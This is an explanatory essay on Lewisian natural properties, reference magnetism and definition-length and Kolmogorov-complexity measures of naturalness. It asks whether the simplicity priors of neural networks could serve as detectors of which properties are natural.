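# Whether simplicity in learned representations could track Lewisian naturalness

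## Natural properties and what it would take to detect them

In metaphysics, a natural property is one that marks an objective similarity in the world. Being electrically charged is a natural property, unlike being either electrically charged or part of a spoon. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its present form in the 1980s and used it in his theories of similarity, laws of nature and meaning. Artificial neural networks learn internal ways of sorting their inputs, and some of these take far less training to learn than others. If the sortings that networks learn easily were also the natural ones, philosophers could measure naturalness to some extent, where so far they have had to rely on argument.

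The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates the distinction with a table of examples. Being a triangle is more natural than being a figure with three, four or five sides, with no side more than one and a half times as long as another. Being charged is more natural than being charged and not part of a fish. The most famous pair is green and grue, which comes from Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before some chosen time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is green, and therefore also grue. So this evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first observed after t.

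"Natural" here is the opposite of "arbitrary" or, in Lewis's word, "gerrymandered", not of "man-made". People who use the notion also mean it to be objective, so if green is more natural than grue, it would have been so even if intelligent life had never existed. Sceptics reply that the ranking only projects human concerns onto the world. A network trained on photographs and text produced by people might reproduce the ranking whichever side is right, so a match with human intuition is weak evidence that naturalness is objective.

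Properties need a ranking because, on the conception Lewis favoured, there are far too many of them. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) takes a property to be any class of things, actual or merely possible, however miscellaneous. As Lewis put it, "Properties carve reality at the joints – and everywhere else as well". A toy world of ten things has 1,024 classes, and therefore 1,024 properties. For any two of those things, 256 classes contain both, 256 contain neither, and 512 contain exactly one. These numbers are the same for two peas as for a pea and a battleship, so counting shared properties can't show how alike two things are.

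Lewis's remedy was to single out a small minority of properties that do make things resemble each other when they share them. The most natural are the perfectly natural properties, and Lewis expected physicists to identify the ones that things in our world have once physics is complete. Other properties are natural to different degrees. Being metallic, for example, may not correspond to a single fundamental respect of resemblance, but it is somewhat natural because it rests on a family of closely related ones. Lewis ranked these less natural properties by how briefly one can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

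### Why use alone does not fix meaning

Philosophers introduced natural properties into the theory of meaning to solve a puzzle. An imaginary language with three names and one predicate illustrates it. Its speakers talk about an emerald, a leaf and a tomato. They accept "E is green" and "L is green", and they reject "T is green". Here are two interpretations of their words.

| Word | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
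|---|---|---|
| "E" | the emerald | the tomato |
| "L" | the leaf | the emerald |
| "T" | the tomato | the leaf |
| "green" | the emerald and the leaf | the tomato and the emerald |

On the permuted interpretation, "E is green" is about the tomato, and the tomato belongs to the class that "green" now stands for, so the sentence is true. "L is green" is also true, and "T is green" is false. The same method works for any one-to-one shuffling π of the objects. If a name stood for a, it now stands for π(a); if a predicate stood for the class F, it now stands for the class of all π(x) with x in F. Then a is in F exactly when π(a) is in the new class. Words like "not", "some" and "exactly two" behave as before, because shuffling neither adds nor removes objects, so accepting more sentences doesn't rule out the permuted interpretation.

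Hilary Putnam used reasoning of this sort to argue against realism. One objection is that emeralds cause people to say "emerald" and tomatoes don't. Putnam answered that any such constraint is just more theory, which adds more sentences for the shuffle to accommodate. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a constraint on reference can hold without anyone accepting a sentence that states it. The constraint he proposed was eligibility, meaning how good a candidate something is to be what a word means, apart from how people use the word. An interpretation fits use by making true what speakers are disposed to say, and it does well on eligibility by assigning natural properties to their predicates. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between the two. A class that contains the tomato and the emerald but not the leaf does badly on eligibility. So does grue, although it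 fits everything people say before t as well as green does. The general thesis that more natural properties are easier to refer to, other things equal, is called reference magnetism.

The puzzle also arises for thought, as Lewis expected, so moving from language to belief does not solve it. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives an example with emeralds. Let f swap each possible world where all emeralds are green with the nearest world where all are grue, and leave every other world alone. Suppose an agent has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both members of each swapped pair. Let C and V be the credences and values that explain her behaviour, and define new ones by C′(f(S)) = C(S) and V′(f(S)) = V(S) for every set of worlds S. The new pair explains her behaviour just as well. Under C she is nearly certain that all emeralds are green, but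 under C′ she is nearly certain that they are all grue.

A harder objection, raised by Chalmers in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, is that naturalness seems to matter more for some words than for others. "Gold" refers to the element, not to a mixed class of the element and fool's gold. But "weight" does not refer to mass, although mass is a more natural quantity, and naturalness seems to matter even less to what "Canberra" names. Chalmers finds that these differences follow speakers' own considered judgements about cases. Naturalness matters for "gold" because people already think of gold as a natural kind of stuff. If it could overrule their judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. He grants, given arguments like Putnam's, that something besides speakers' theories must tie words to the world,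 but he doubts that naturalness does so. If he is right, predicting reference would require knowing what the users of each word take themselves to be talking about, in addition to a single ranking of properties by naturalness.

### Whether Lewis believed in magnets

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held the simple magnet theory. Lewis's account of language started from conventions about whole sentences: people try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect others to do the same. On Schwarz's reading, naturalness plays two small roles in this account. It extends the rules of the language to sentences too long for anyone to use, and it excludes bizarre beliefs that happen to fit a person's behaviour, such as the belief that mushroom soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Schwarz thinks Lewis could have given up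 both roles without great damage, or filled them with a subjective or language-relative standard of simplicity. He takes the 1984 theory to be a position Lewis defended on Putnam's terms. Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, likewise treats the account of reference he discusses as a simplified stand-in. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride have offered what they call decisive evidence against this reading, but Schwarz says in *Lewis on magnetism* that it does not convince him.

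Weatherson takes a middle position, on which naturalness affects meaning indirectly. Naturalness helps determine which beliefs are reasonable given the evidence, a good interpreter attributes reasonable beliefs, beliefs support linguistic conventions, and conventions give sentences their meanings. On this view, "use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb for working out what "green" means in a language one mostly understands. It fails for a language one has to interpret from scratch, where it might favour a reading, due to Williams, on which ordinary sentences describe some elegant mathematical structure. Weatherson replies that this reading doesn't explain why Daniels walks to the fridge when O'Leary says the beer is in it.

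For machine learning, how naturalness affects reference matters more than which view Lewis held. On the magnet theory, a ranking of properties by naturalness directly affects what words refer to. Weatherson's version starts instead from a standard for generalising from limited evidence, and a learning algorithm has at least something like that.

### Representations, features and detectors

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers, then turns that list into another, layer by layer, until it produces an output. The list at a given layer is the network's learned representation of the photograph. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce its errors, and these settings determine which numbers each photograph gets. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A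 feature is a direction in such a space, or some other component of the representation, that responds to a property of the input. For example, photographs of green things might lie far out along one direction and photographs of everything else near zero. If most of the green things in the training photographs were plants, this feature could just as well be responding to foliage.

Infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of training examples and disagree elsewhere. A given network and training method will tend to settle on some of these functions before others, and this tendency is a learned simplicity prior. It selects among functions that fit the data, much as eligibility selects among interpretations that fit use. The two may not select in the same way, but they are similar enough to make the comparison worth trying.

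In this report, a detector is any procedure that takes trained models and candidate properties and returns a ranking meant to match naturalness or eligibility. One crude detector would train networks to recognise each candidate and rank the candidates by how many examples the networks needed. Others might rank each property by how few features must be combined to capture it, how many bits it takes to specify, or whether separately trained models come to represent it similarly, which researchers call convergence.

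The form in which someone supplies the candidate properties matters. If they supply green and grue as lists of labelled photographs, all taken before t, the lists are identical, and no procedure can use them to rank one property above the other. To tell the two apart, the detector needs cases from after t or a definition, and the networks need an input that carries the time of observation. But whoever chooses a network's inputs has already done some of the sorting. A camera records colour at every pixel and usually no date, so if green proves easier to learn than grue, that is partly because the input came from a camera.

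### Checking a detector without an answer key

A detector of naturalness can't be calibrated against fixed points, as a thermometer can with melting ice and boiling water, because nobody has a list of the perfectly natural properties. The familiar pairs of more and less natural properties, such as green and grue, are too few and too easy to do more than rule out very poor detectors.

A way round this comes from a dispute among metaphysicians. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, suggest that enthusiasts and sceptics stop asking whether some properties "really are" more natural. They should list the roles that Lewis gave to naturalness and ask how many of them any single ranking of properties can play. One can put the same question to a detector's output, and it makes no use of the word "natural". Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven roles. Seven of them bear on detection:

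- Supervenience: no two possible worlds differ in any way without differing in how the perfectly natural properties are distributed.
- Independence: the perfectly natural properties are free of redundancy, so that, on the weakest version, the facts about one never follow from the facts about all the rest.
- Simplicity: one property is more natural than another exactly when it has a simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties.
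- Laws: the laws of nature all follow from some proposition that one can express simply in terms of perfectly natural properties.
- Similarity: the more natural a property is, the more it makes for similarity among the things that share it.
- Magnetism: the more natural a property is, the easier it is to refer to, other things equal.
- Necessity: how natural a property is could not have been otherwise.

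Experiments on trained models can provide much more evidence about some of these roles than others. Supervenience and Independence concern every possible world, but an experiment can show at most whether the top-ranked properties are enough to reconstruct its data set without redundancy. Even a perfect result would not show that those properties are natural, because a complete and economical description of the world can use unnatural ones. Dorr and Hawthorne note that if a set of properties satisfies both roles, so does the set of their negations. One can also keep F and replace G with "F if and only if G", since G can be recovered from the two together.

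The laws criterion is easier to apply, at least where physicists already know the equations, because a good ranking should put near the top the quantities that make those equations short when written in terms of them. Under the necessity criterion, it is no objection alone that a detector's readings will depend on the data and the network's design, since a thermometer's readings also depend on its glass. But it would count against the detector if the order of its ranking changed whenever someone changed the training set or the architecture.

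Dorr and Hawthorne give the metaphor of magnetism some literal content. A property is easier to refer to when a community's usage has to be right in fewer small details, much as a large region of a target is easier to hit than the bullseye. To make "easier" exact, they suggest a measure over physically possible worlds, like those physicists use. The easier a property is to refer to, the larger the share of these worlds in which somebody refers to it. If there are intelligent beings on other planets, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than for the three-to-five-sided figures above. Separately trained networks could serve as a small sample of possible thinkers, but a badly skewed one, since so many of them learn from human writing and photographs.

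The roles may conflict. Given three objects, each extremely unlike the other two, any property either applies to at least two of them or fails to apply to at least two, so either the property or its negation has two extremely dissimilar instances. On a straightforward reading of Similarity, a property and its negation can therefore never both be even moderately natural. Simplicity implies that they are almost equally natural, because defining not-F takes only one more symbol than defining F. A detector based on distances between representations and one based on definition length could therefore disagree even if both worked correctly.

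Supervenience and Magnetism are also hard to satisfy together, because the properties that are easiest to refer to are probably too few to fix everything else. For example, if two particles differ only in mass, one way to account for the difference is to count properties such as having a mass of 4.183748 grams as perfectly natural. Yet hardly any community, in any world, would have a word for that exact mass. Dorr and Hawthorne show that success in one role is poor evidence of success in the others. They do not conclude that the roles are incompatible, and looser readings of "similar" or "other things equal" make them somewhat easier to reconcile.

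### Naturalness or only eligibility

A detector could therefore aim to find either naturalness or eligibility. Detecting naturalness means finding one ranking of properties that plays most of the roles together, including those involving fundamental physics, and that would be the same regardless of what anyone cared about. Detecting eligibility means identifying which properties are good candidates for the meanings of words. Evidence for this could come from thinkers and their habits, and the ranking might depend a good deal on what those thinkers are like.

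Weatherson gives a reason to expect the targets to diverge. He distinguishes the naturalness that matters in metaphysics from the naturalness that matters in inductive reasoning. Colours are easy to generalise about, but they contribute little to objective similarity and play no central part in the laws. Being an electron is highly natural in the metaphysical sense, but the mass of one electron is evidence about the mass of others only for someone who already knows that electrons form a natural class. Dorr and Hawthorne object that this relies on too simple a notion of what makes a property fit for induction. The colour example is still hard to dismiss, and Weatherson argues that Lewis's theory of content needs the inductive kind of naturalness. He adds that this kind might vary between worlds and might even depend on how humans actually generalise. A detector that ranked green above being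 an electron would therefore fail to track metaphysical naturalness, though it could still track the inductive kind.

Dorr and Hawthorne discuss a form of moral realism on which moral permissibility is very easy to refer to. On this view, any community with a word that regulates conduct in a certain characteristic way refers to permissibility, however foreign the community's moral judgements. If permissibility is also perfectly natural, it threatens Independence, because it has so many necessary connections with other properties. If it is not perfectly natural, it should have a short definition in perfectly natural terms, and nobody has found one in the vocabulary of physics. Someone who accepts this realism should want a detector of eligibility to rank permissibility near the top, but a detector that follows length of definition from physics may well rank it near the bottom.

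## Measuring naturalness by length of definition

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis wrote that "chains of definability" connect the perfectly natural properties to all the others. The chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer for properties that no word could easily mean. To measure naturalness this way, one has to choose a language, decide what counts as a definition, find the shortest one and measure its length.

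### How the count works

The canonical language's only non-logical words stand for perfectly natural properties. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* reconstructs it, the language also has a few logical words: "and", "not", "everything", "is identical to", and perhaps "overlaps". A formula with a blank in it defines a property if, necessarily, exactly the things that have the property satisfy the formula. The match must be necessary because, if every charged thing merely happened to weigh less than a ton, "charged and lighter than a ton" would pick out exactly the charged things without defining what it is to be charged.

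Any property has many definitions. For example, being charged is equivalent to being either charged and heavy or charged and not heavy. The measure therefore uses the shortest definition, and the simplest way to measure its length is to count connectives such as "and" and "not". A higher score means a less natural property. Suppose having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural. Each scores 0, and having both scores 1.

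Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, borrows a slightly bigger example from the metaphysician Theodore Sider, a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom:

∃x∃y(Ex ∧ Py ∧ Rxy)

In words, there is an electron and a proton, and the electron orbits the proton. The formula has two connectives. A proper definition would add that the atom consists of these two particles, and it would replace "proton" with a description in terms of quarks, so the true score is higher. A definition of being a water molecule has to include two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom and the bonds between them. A definition of being wooden has to describe all the molecules that make up wood and how they fit together, so being wooden counts as less natural than being a water molecule.

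An interpretation assigns something to every word of a language, and Williams scores it by adding up the scores of the properties it assigns. For example, if an interpretation of a language with two predicates assigns "positively charged and one kilogram in mass" (score 1) to one and "hydrogen atom" (score 2, on the simplified definition) to the other, it scores 3. The only general way to define the properties that a permuted interpretation assigns is to add a description of the permutation to the original definitions, which takes at least one more connective for each. The permuted interpretation therefore scores at least 5, which is worse than the original's 3.

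The reason for adding up the lengths of definitions comes from Lewis's theory of laws, as Williams (2007) explains in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalisations in the best theory of the world's particular facts, and that a good theory is simple as well as accurate. Without the simplicity requirement, nothing would exclude a useless extra law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light, since no actual fact contradicts it. Lewis judged a theory's simplicity by writing it in the canonical language, because otherwise a theorist could make any theory look simple by inventing a single predicate for it. An interpretation is also a theory, made up of clauses such as "'is an atom' applies to a thing if and only if it is an atom". Its length in the canonical language is roughly the sum of the lengths of the definitions on the right-hand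 sides. So eligibility is ordinary simplicity applied to theories of meaning, and Lewis did not have to invent it just to answer Putnam.

Permuted interpretations will probably have longer definitions, but this isn't guaranteed, because a permutation might happen to produce properties with short definitions. For example, swapping i and −i throughout the complex numbers preserves every arithmetical truth, and neither has the simpler definition. Williams thinks Lewis could accept a little indeterminacy in cases this abstruse.

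### Which logical words to allow

Xavier de Melo, in *Position-relative Naturalness*, compares being red and round with being red or round, pretending that being red and being round are perfectly natural. Being red and round should be the more natural of the two, but each has a definition with one connective. Changing the logical vocabulary can break the tie, but which property gets the shorter definition depends on the change.

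| Connectives in the language | Cost of "red and round" | Cost of "red or round" |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not" | 1 | 1 |
| "and", "not" | 1 | 4 |
| "or", "not" | 4 | 1 |
| "neither … nor" | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, for example, "red or round" becomes "not (not red and not round)", with three negations and one conjunction. A language that allowed any connective would be even worse, because a single invented connective could join twenty-five properties in an arbitrary pattern and add only 1 to the definition's length. Williams suggests that a follower of Lewis should treat some logical operations as elite, just as some properties are, so that conjunction might qualify but the twenty-five-place connective would not.

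Sider developed an answer of this kind in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He extends naturalness, which he calls "structure", from properties to what words of every grammatical category express, so one can ask whether "and" or "there is" expresses something natural, just as one can ask it about "charged". In the canonical language, every word, including the logical words, then stands for something perfectly natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider holds that at least one of "and" and "or" is structural, that at least one of "some" and "every" is too, and that "necessarily" is not.

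If Sider is right, the world determines which row of the table is correct, not a logician's convenience. But nobody knows which row that is. His claim about "and" and "or" is compatible with both the second row and the third, which put the two properties in opposite orders. Lewis had less basis for choosing a row. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* reads him as simply stipulating a list of logical words, with the odd result that identity and overlap count as maximally natural even if they are not among the perfectly natural relations.

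### Definitions that never end

Sider had earlier raised the more basic worry, in *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness* (1995), that many of the properties people want to compare, including green and grue, may have only infinite definitions in perfectly natural terms.

Suppose the perfectly natural mass properties are exact ones, such as having a mass of 3.12 grams. Having a mass between 100 and 105 grams then covers infinitely many of them, and a definition with no other vocabulary for mass would have to list them all. Being a table is harder to define, because infinitely many arrangements of particles would make a table and no short formula obviously covers them.

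If green has an infinitely long definition, then grue's definition is equally long, because adding a clause about the time of observation to an infinite string leaves its length infinite. The measure therefore can't rank green as more natural than grue, though people use this pair to explain what naturalness is. One could try to rank infinite definitions by how regular they are, preferring lists that follow a rule, but that ranking wouldn't be based on length.

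The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* reports that Sider later became more hopeful that the properties people care about have finite definitions. He also came to think that length of definition was not enough, and that it might matter whether a property appears in simple and strong generalisations. Scientists can sensibly look for such properties, but different generalisations hold in different possible worlds, so a property's naturalness would vary between worlds, and Lewis held that it does not.

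### Short definitions of unnatural properties

Even if every property has a finite definition, ranking properties by the length of their definitions places many unnatural ones high. Suppose that being positively charged and having spin ½ are perfectly natural. Being positively charged or having spin ½ then takes only one connective to define, so it ranks above being a hydrogen atom. Xavier de Melo proposes that "or" should count for more than "and" when measuring length, which helps in small cases like this one.

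Measuring naturalness by length of definition can rank arbitrary properties above ordinary ones. Take ten perfectly natural properties that are independent of one another. They sort things into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types, and any selection of these types is a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Each can be defined by listing its types. The longest list, which includes every type, needs 9,216 "and"s, 5,120 "not"s and 1,023 "or"s, or 15,359 connectives in all. Unless being a cat can be defined from fundamental physics in 15,359 connectives or fewer, the measure ranks every one of these arbitrary selections as more natural than being a cat. Giving "or" a fixed extra weight raises the total, but the ranking stays the same if the definition of being a cat is long enough.

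This may not be a problem for the theory of reference, because an interpretation on which "cat" meant one of these selections would not come close to fitting how people use the word. It is a problem for similarity, though, because two cats plainly have more in common than two things that merely fall under the same arbitrary selection. Gómez Sánchez (2022), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly claims that being in pain, even if it has a finite definition in fundamental terms, is more natural than certain properties with strictly simpler definitions.

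Xavier de Melo's own counterexample uses two definitions of the same length. He supposes that set membership is a perfectly natural relation. "Something is a member of x" then defines having members, and "x is a member of something" defines being a member. The formulas differ only in which side of the relation they leave blank, so no reasonable measure of length can separate them. Yet having members distinguishes the non-empty sets from everything else, while on standard set theory even Socrates and a desk are members of something. He argues that being a member contributes nothing to resemblance, because if God annihilated all the sets, Socrates and Plato would be just as alike as before. He keeps Lewis's definitional approach but lets a relation be more natural from one side than from the other.

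Names cause a cruder failure, which Xavier de Melo credits to Dorr and Hawthorne. If the canonical language contains names for sets, one can define any property as being a member of F, where "F" names the set of its instances. Grue then gets a very short definition, and so does every other property that isn't perfectly natural. Anyone who defends this measure has to keep such names out of the language.

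### Interpreting a language as arithmetic

Williams objects to the simplified theory of reference from 1984, and the objection applies even if we grant Lewis finite definitions and a settled logical vocabulary. On the version Williams considers, an interpretation fits use if it makes true all the platitudes that a community finds too obvious to question (its "total theory"). Williams assumes that these platitudes are consistent and don't require infinitely many things to exist.

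The argument uses a 1949 theorem of the logician Leon Henkin. Every consistent theory in first-order logic has a model, which is a collection of objects and an assignment of them to the theory's words that makes all its sentences true. Henkin's proof shows how to build the model. Williams illustrates the method with a theory of two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". First, one invents a name for an example of each, so that Fido is a dog and Betsy is not. Next, one settles every other question that the vocabulary can express, in any consistent way. Finally, one assigns the names to two different objects and applies "dog" to the one named "Fido" but not to the one named "Betsy". The objects can be anything, including numbers. If "Fido" stands for 0, "Betsy" stands for 1, and "dog" applies to 0 alone, both sentences are true.

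Williams applies the same recipe to a community's total theory. If we add the statement that there are exactly n things, for some n that the platitudes allow, the recipe yields a model made of the numbers from 0 to n − 1. We can specify this model by listing what each predicate applies to, which takes at most n entries for a one-place predicate and n² pairs for a two-place predicate. The number of connectives in the whole list, m, is enormous but finite, and it does not depend on what dogs and tables are made of.

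Permuted interpretations have longer definitions than the intended interpretation because describing one requires describing the intended interpretation and then adding to it. The list of numbers can be described without the intended interpretation, so whether its definition is shorter depends on how long the intended definitions are.

Those definitions do depend on what things are made of. Suppose that, written in terms of quarks and electrons, they contain L connectives and use words for quarks k times. Consider a world just like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, and the perfectly natural properties belong to those. There, a definition with c connectives replaces each word for a quark, so the total rises from L to L + kc. Another layer below that one raises it again. Possible worlds can have any number of layers, so the total can exceed any given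 number, including m.

The people in all these worlds accept the same platitudes, and the list of numbers makes those platitudes true in every world. In a world with enough layers, the numerical interpretation therefore fits use as well as the intended one and is simpler, so on Lewis's measure the inhabitants' word "London" does not refer to London. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. He does not claim that the numerical interpretation is the best one in these worlds, since a third, equally strange interpretation might beat both.

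It is hard to believe that people who act exactly as we do, in surroundings that match ours down to the quarks, could be talking about numbers because of what quarks are made of. Our own world might also be Pythagorean. The number m is huge, but the definitions of tables and people are also extremely long, and Williams sees no reason to think that m is larger than their length. On this theory, nobody could know that our words refer to ordinary things, even if they do.

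### Whether the argument can be blocked

Drobňák replies that Williams has shown only that the fit of the numerical interpretation is independent of microphysics, not that its naturalness is. Naturalness is length of definition in fundamental terms, which for Lewis are the terms of physics, so an interpretation with no definitional link to physics has no score and cannot be compared with the others. Scoring it in a separate mathematical vocabulary would not help. If it needed 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms and the intended interpretation needed 2,500 in physical terms, Drobňák thinks picking the smaller number would be like judging a high-jump contest with one jump in centimetres and the other in inches. He concludes that a fair comparison has to define all the candidates from the same fundamental properties.

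Numbers would then need physical definitions. Drobňák suggests defining each number by its role in a larger theory that also mentions physical things, and then defining those things in fundamental terms. These definitions are long because each one contains several others. For example, defining being stressed by its role in biology might involve mentioning raised levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol, and all three hormones then have to be defined. The numerical interpretation would need such definitions for everything, and the intended interpretation only for some things, so Drobňák expects the intended one to be shorter. Extra layers of physics would then lengthen the definitions of the numbers too.

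Williams states that the added length of definition is fixed only if mathematical vocabulary is perfectly natural, or at least has a finite definition in perfectly natural terms that is the same in every world. Drobňák in effect rejects this assumption, with some support from Lewis's reliance on physics. But the argument doesn't need numbers, because Henkin's recipe works with objects of any kind. One of the many-layered worlds could also contain n tiny particles of a fundamental kind found nowhere else, which appear one after another without anyone noticing. We could then pick out each particle in purely physical terms, by exactly how many came before it. An interpretation built from these particles meets Drobňák's requirement, and the length it adds depends on n, not on the number of layers between the bottom level and the tables.

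A better reply is that the argument works only against the simplified theory, on which fitting use means making accepted sentences true. Williams says that he has not argued against Lewis's convention-based account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a distant planet matches people's picture of the Earth better than the Earth does. If only the truth of accepted sentences counted, all the names people use might refer to things on that planet. Conventions exclude this because they connect sentences with beliefs, and nobody on Earth has detailed beliefs about the distant planet or expects others to have them. Similarly, someone who says "the dog is out" normally has a belief about a dog and none about the number 0.

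This reply assumes that something already makes the belief a belief about a dog, and Lewis needed naturalness again at that step. Williams points out that one could apply the simplified theory to thought by taking the total theory to be the sentences a person accepts in an inner language. The numerical interpretation would then be a rival account of what people believe. The best answer is then probably Weatherson's, that beliefs about numbers would not explain what people do.

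Even so, the ranking of properties could change if quarks turned out to have parts. Suppose that being cubical, which is mostly a matter of spatial arrangement, has a definition with 12 connectives that uses words for quarks twice. Being metallic, which is mostly a matter of composition, has a definition with 8 connectives that uses words for quarks four times. (The real numbers would be vastly larger.) Being metallic is then more natural, because its definition has fewer connectives. If each word for quarks must itself be defined using 5 connectives, the totals become 12 + 10 = 22 for being cubical and 8 + 20 = 28 for being metallic. The order has reversed, unless the new vocabulary allows a shorter definition. It would be surprising if the relative naturalness of being cubical and being metallic depended on whether quarks have parts.

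### Two repairs and what they cost

One repair, which *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* calls macronaturalism, puts perfectly natural properties at every level of science. The argument is that there are perfectly natural properties wherever there are law-like connections, causes and real similarities, and that biologists and geologists find these just as physicists do. Jonathan Schaffer has defended a view of this sort. If being a cell is perfectly natural, and so scores 0, any layers beneath the quarks cannot lengthen the definition of anything definable in terms of cells.

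Counting the properties studied by every science as perfectly natural has serious drawbacks. Lewis wanted the perfectly natural properties to be free of redundancy, but the biological facts seem to follow once the physical facts are fixed. To avoid the redundancy, one would have to say that an exact physical copy of a cat could differ from it biologically. Biological kinds also have blurred edges, so some vagueness would belong to the basic structure of the world. If psychology and linguistics count as sciences, then believing and referring may be perfectly natural, and we would be assuming reference in a theory meant to explain it. Many words would still need long definitions, because the sciences have no vocabulary for shoes, most everyday actions or cruelty. Williams finds it embarrassing that a local problem about meaning would require such a large change in metaphysics.

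The other repair treats "more natural than" as basic instead of defining it. Green is then more natural than grue, and no definition from physics has to show why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis took seriously late in life the possibility of a world with ever finer structure, with no lowest level and no perfectly natural properties. In such a world, there would be no perfectly natural properties from which to measure length of definition, but some properties could still be more natural than others. However, Lewis also used perfect naturalness elsewhere, for example to define exact duplication, and his later attempt to define duplication without it ran into problems.

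Another difficulty concerns whole interpretations. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes a language with three predicates and three candidate interpretations, A, B and C. These assign the predicates properties with the following ranks.

| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's property | B's property | C's property |
| "tree" | B's property | C's property | A's property |
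| "human" | C's property | A's property | B's property |

If interpretation A assigns more natural properties than B to two words out of three, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, then majority rule picks no best interpretation. Lewis's measure avoids this problem because the lengths of definitions can be added across words. A ranking alone provides no numbers to add, and building them into the basic notion of naturalness would make that notion much richer. A detector that returned only an ordering of properties would have the same problem, since it could rank two candidates for one word but could not always choose between interpretations of a whole language.

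(Williams also considers measuring definitions in a human language such as English, which cuts the link between eligibility and naturalness.)

### Consequences for detection

A detector can respond only to differences that show up in its data. Two worlds that differ only below the level of quarks contain the same photographs and books. Networks trained on them in the same way would be identical, and so would any ranking of properties extracted from them. But the lengths of definitions would differ between the two worlds, and the order of the properties might differ too, as with being cubical and being metallic. If the order does differ, no detector that works from photographs and books could agree with Lewis's count in both worlds.

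If a detector of naturalness disagrees with definition length about tables and people, definition length seems more likely to be wrong. A detector that matched definition length perfectly would rank an astronomical number of arbitrary ways of sorting particles as more natural than being a cat, and it would give green no advantage over grue if both have only infinite definitions. Agreement with definition length is therefore a reasonable test of a detector only for properties close to fundamental physics, where definitions are short enough to write down.

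Williams ends by asking whether some other objective way exists to separate the interesting large-scale properties from the gerrymandered ones, without extravagant metaphysics and without assuming facts about meaning. One obvious candidate is how easily a network learns a property. But researchers would have to measure this on data that people had not already sorted using the words in question, because naturalness was supposed to explain what those words mean.

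## Description length and the choice of language

Counting connectives is a crude way to measure complexity, because the hundredth repetition of a phrase adds as much to the count as the first. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each developed a better measure, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. This measure needs no list of perfectly natural properties, so it might rank green above grue even while physics is incomplete.

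### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because short programs are scarce. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, so in practice people use an approximation, such as the length of the shortest program they can find in a fixed time.

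Dorr and Hawthorne remark that Lewis could have ranked a definition by the number of states in the smallest Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) that prints it, which they think would fit the spirit of his view. Long but regular definitions would then count as simple, and so would some infinite ones. For example, Sider's *Lewis on Naturalness* lists "causing or being a prime number of feet from" as an unnatural relation. In terms of exact distances, the part about primes has an endless definition: two feet from, or three, or five, and so on. A short program can print that list for ever, so this part gets a finite score. But if the possible masses between 100 and 105 grams form a continuum, no program can print an entry for each, because there are too many to put in a sequence.

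The new measure still ranks being a cat below all 2¹⁰²⁴ arbitrary selections from 1,024 types, as counting connectives did, unless a program of about 128 bytes can print a definition of a cat in terms of fundamental physics. A table of 1,024 ones and zeros specifies any of these selections, and a short fixed program can turn the table into a definition. Each selection therefore takes little more than 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes.

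A related method compares hypotheses by how well they help to compress data. It is called minimum description length, and Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978. In its simplest form, one chooses the hypothesis H that makes this sum smallest for the data D:

L(H) + L(D given H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. Suppose 998 of a thousand emeralds are green and two are blue. Listing their colours one by one takes 1,000 bits. "They are all green" takes a few bits, and pointing out the two exceptions takes about ten bits each, so the total is under 40. The sum L(H) + L(D given H) resembles Lewis's balance between use and eligibility, because L(D given H) is large when the hypothesis fits badly and L(H) is large when it is contrived.

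### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal languages, meaning that each can express every program. Then there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U and K_V are the complexities measured in the two languages. To prove it, write an interpreter for V in the language U and put it in front of the shortest V program for x. The result is a U program that prints x, and c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

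The constant doesn't depend on x, so it hardly matters for long enough strings. An interpreter of 10,000 bits adds 0.01 bits per symbol to a string of a million symbols, and 0.00001 bits per symbol to a string of a billion. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if one fixes the string first and picks the languages afterwards, the two complexities can differ by any amount.

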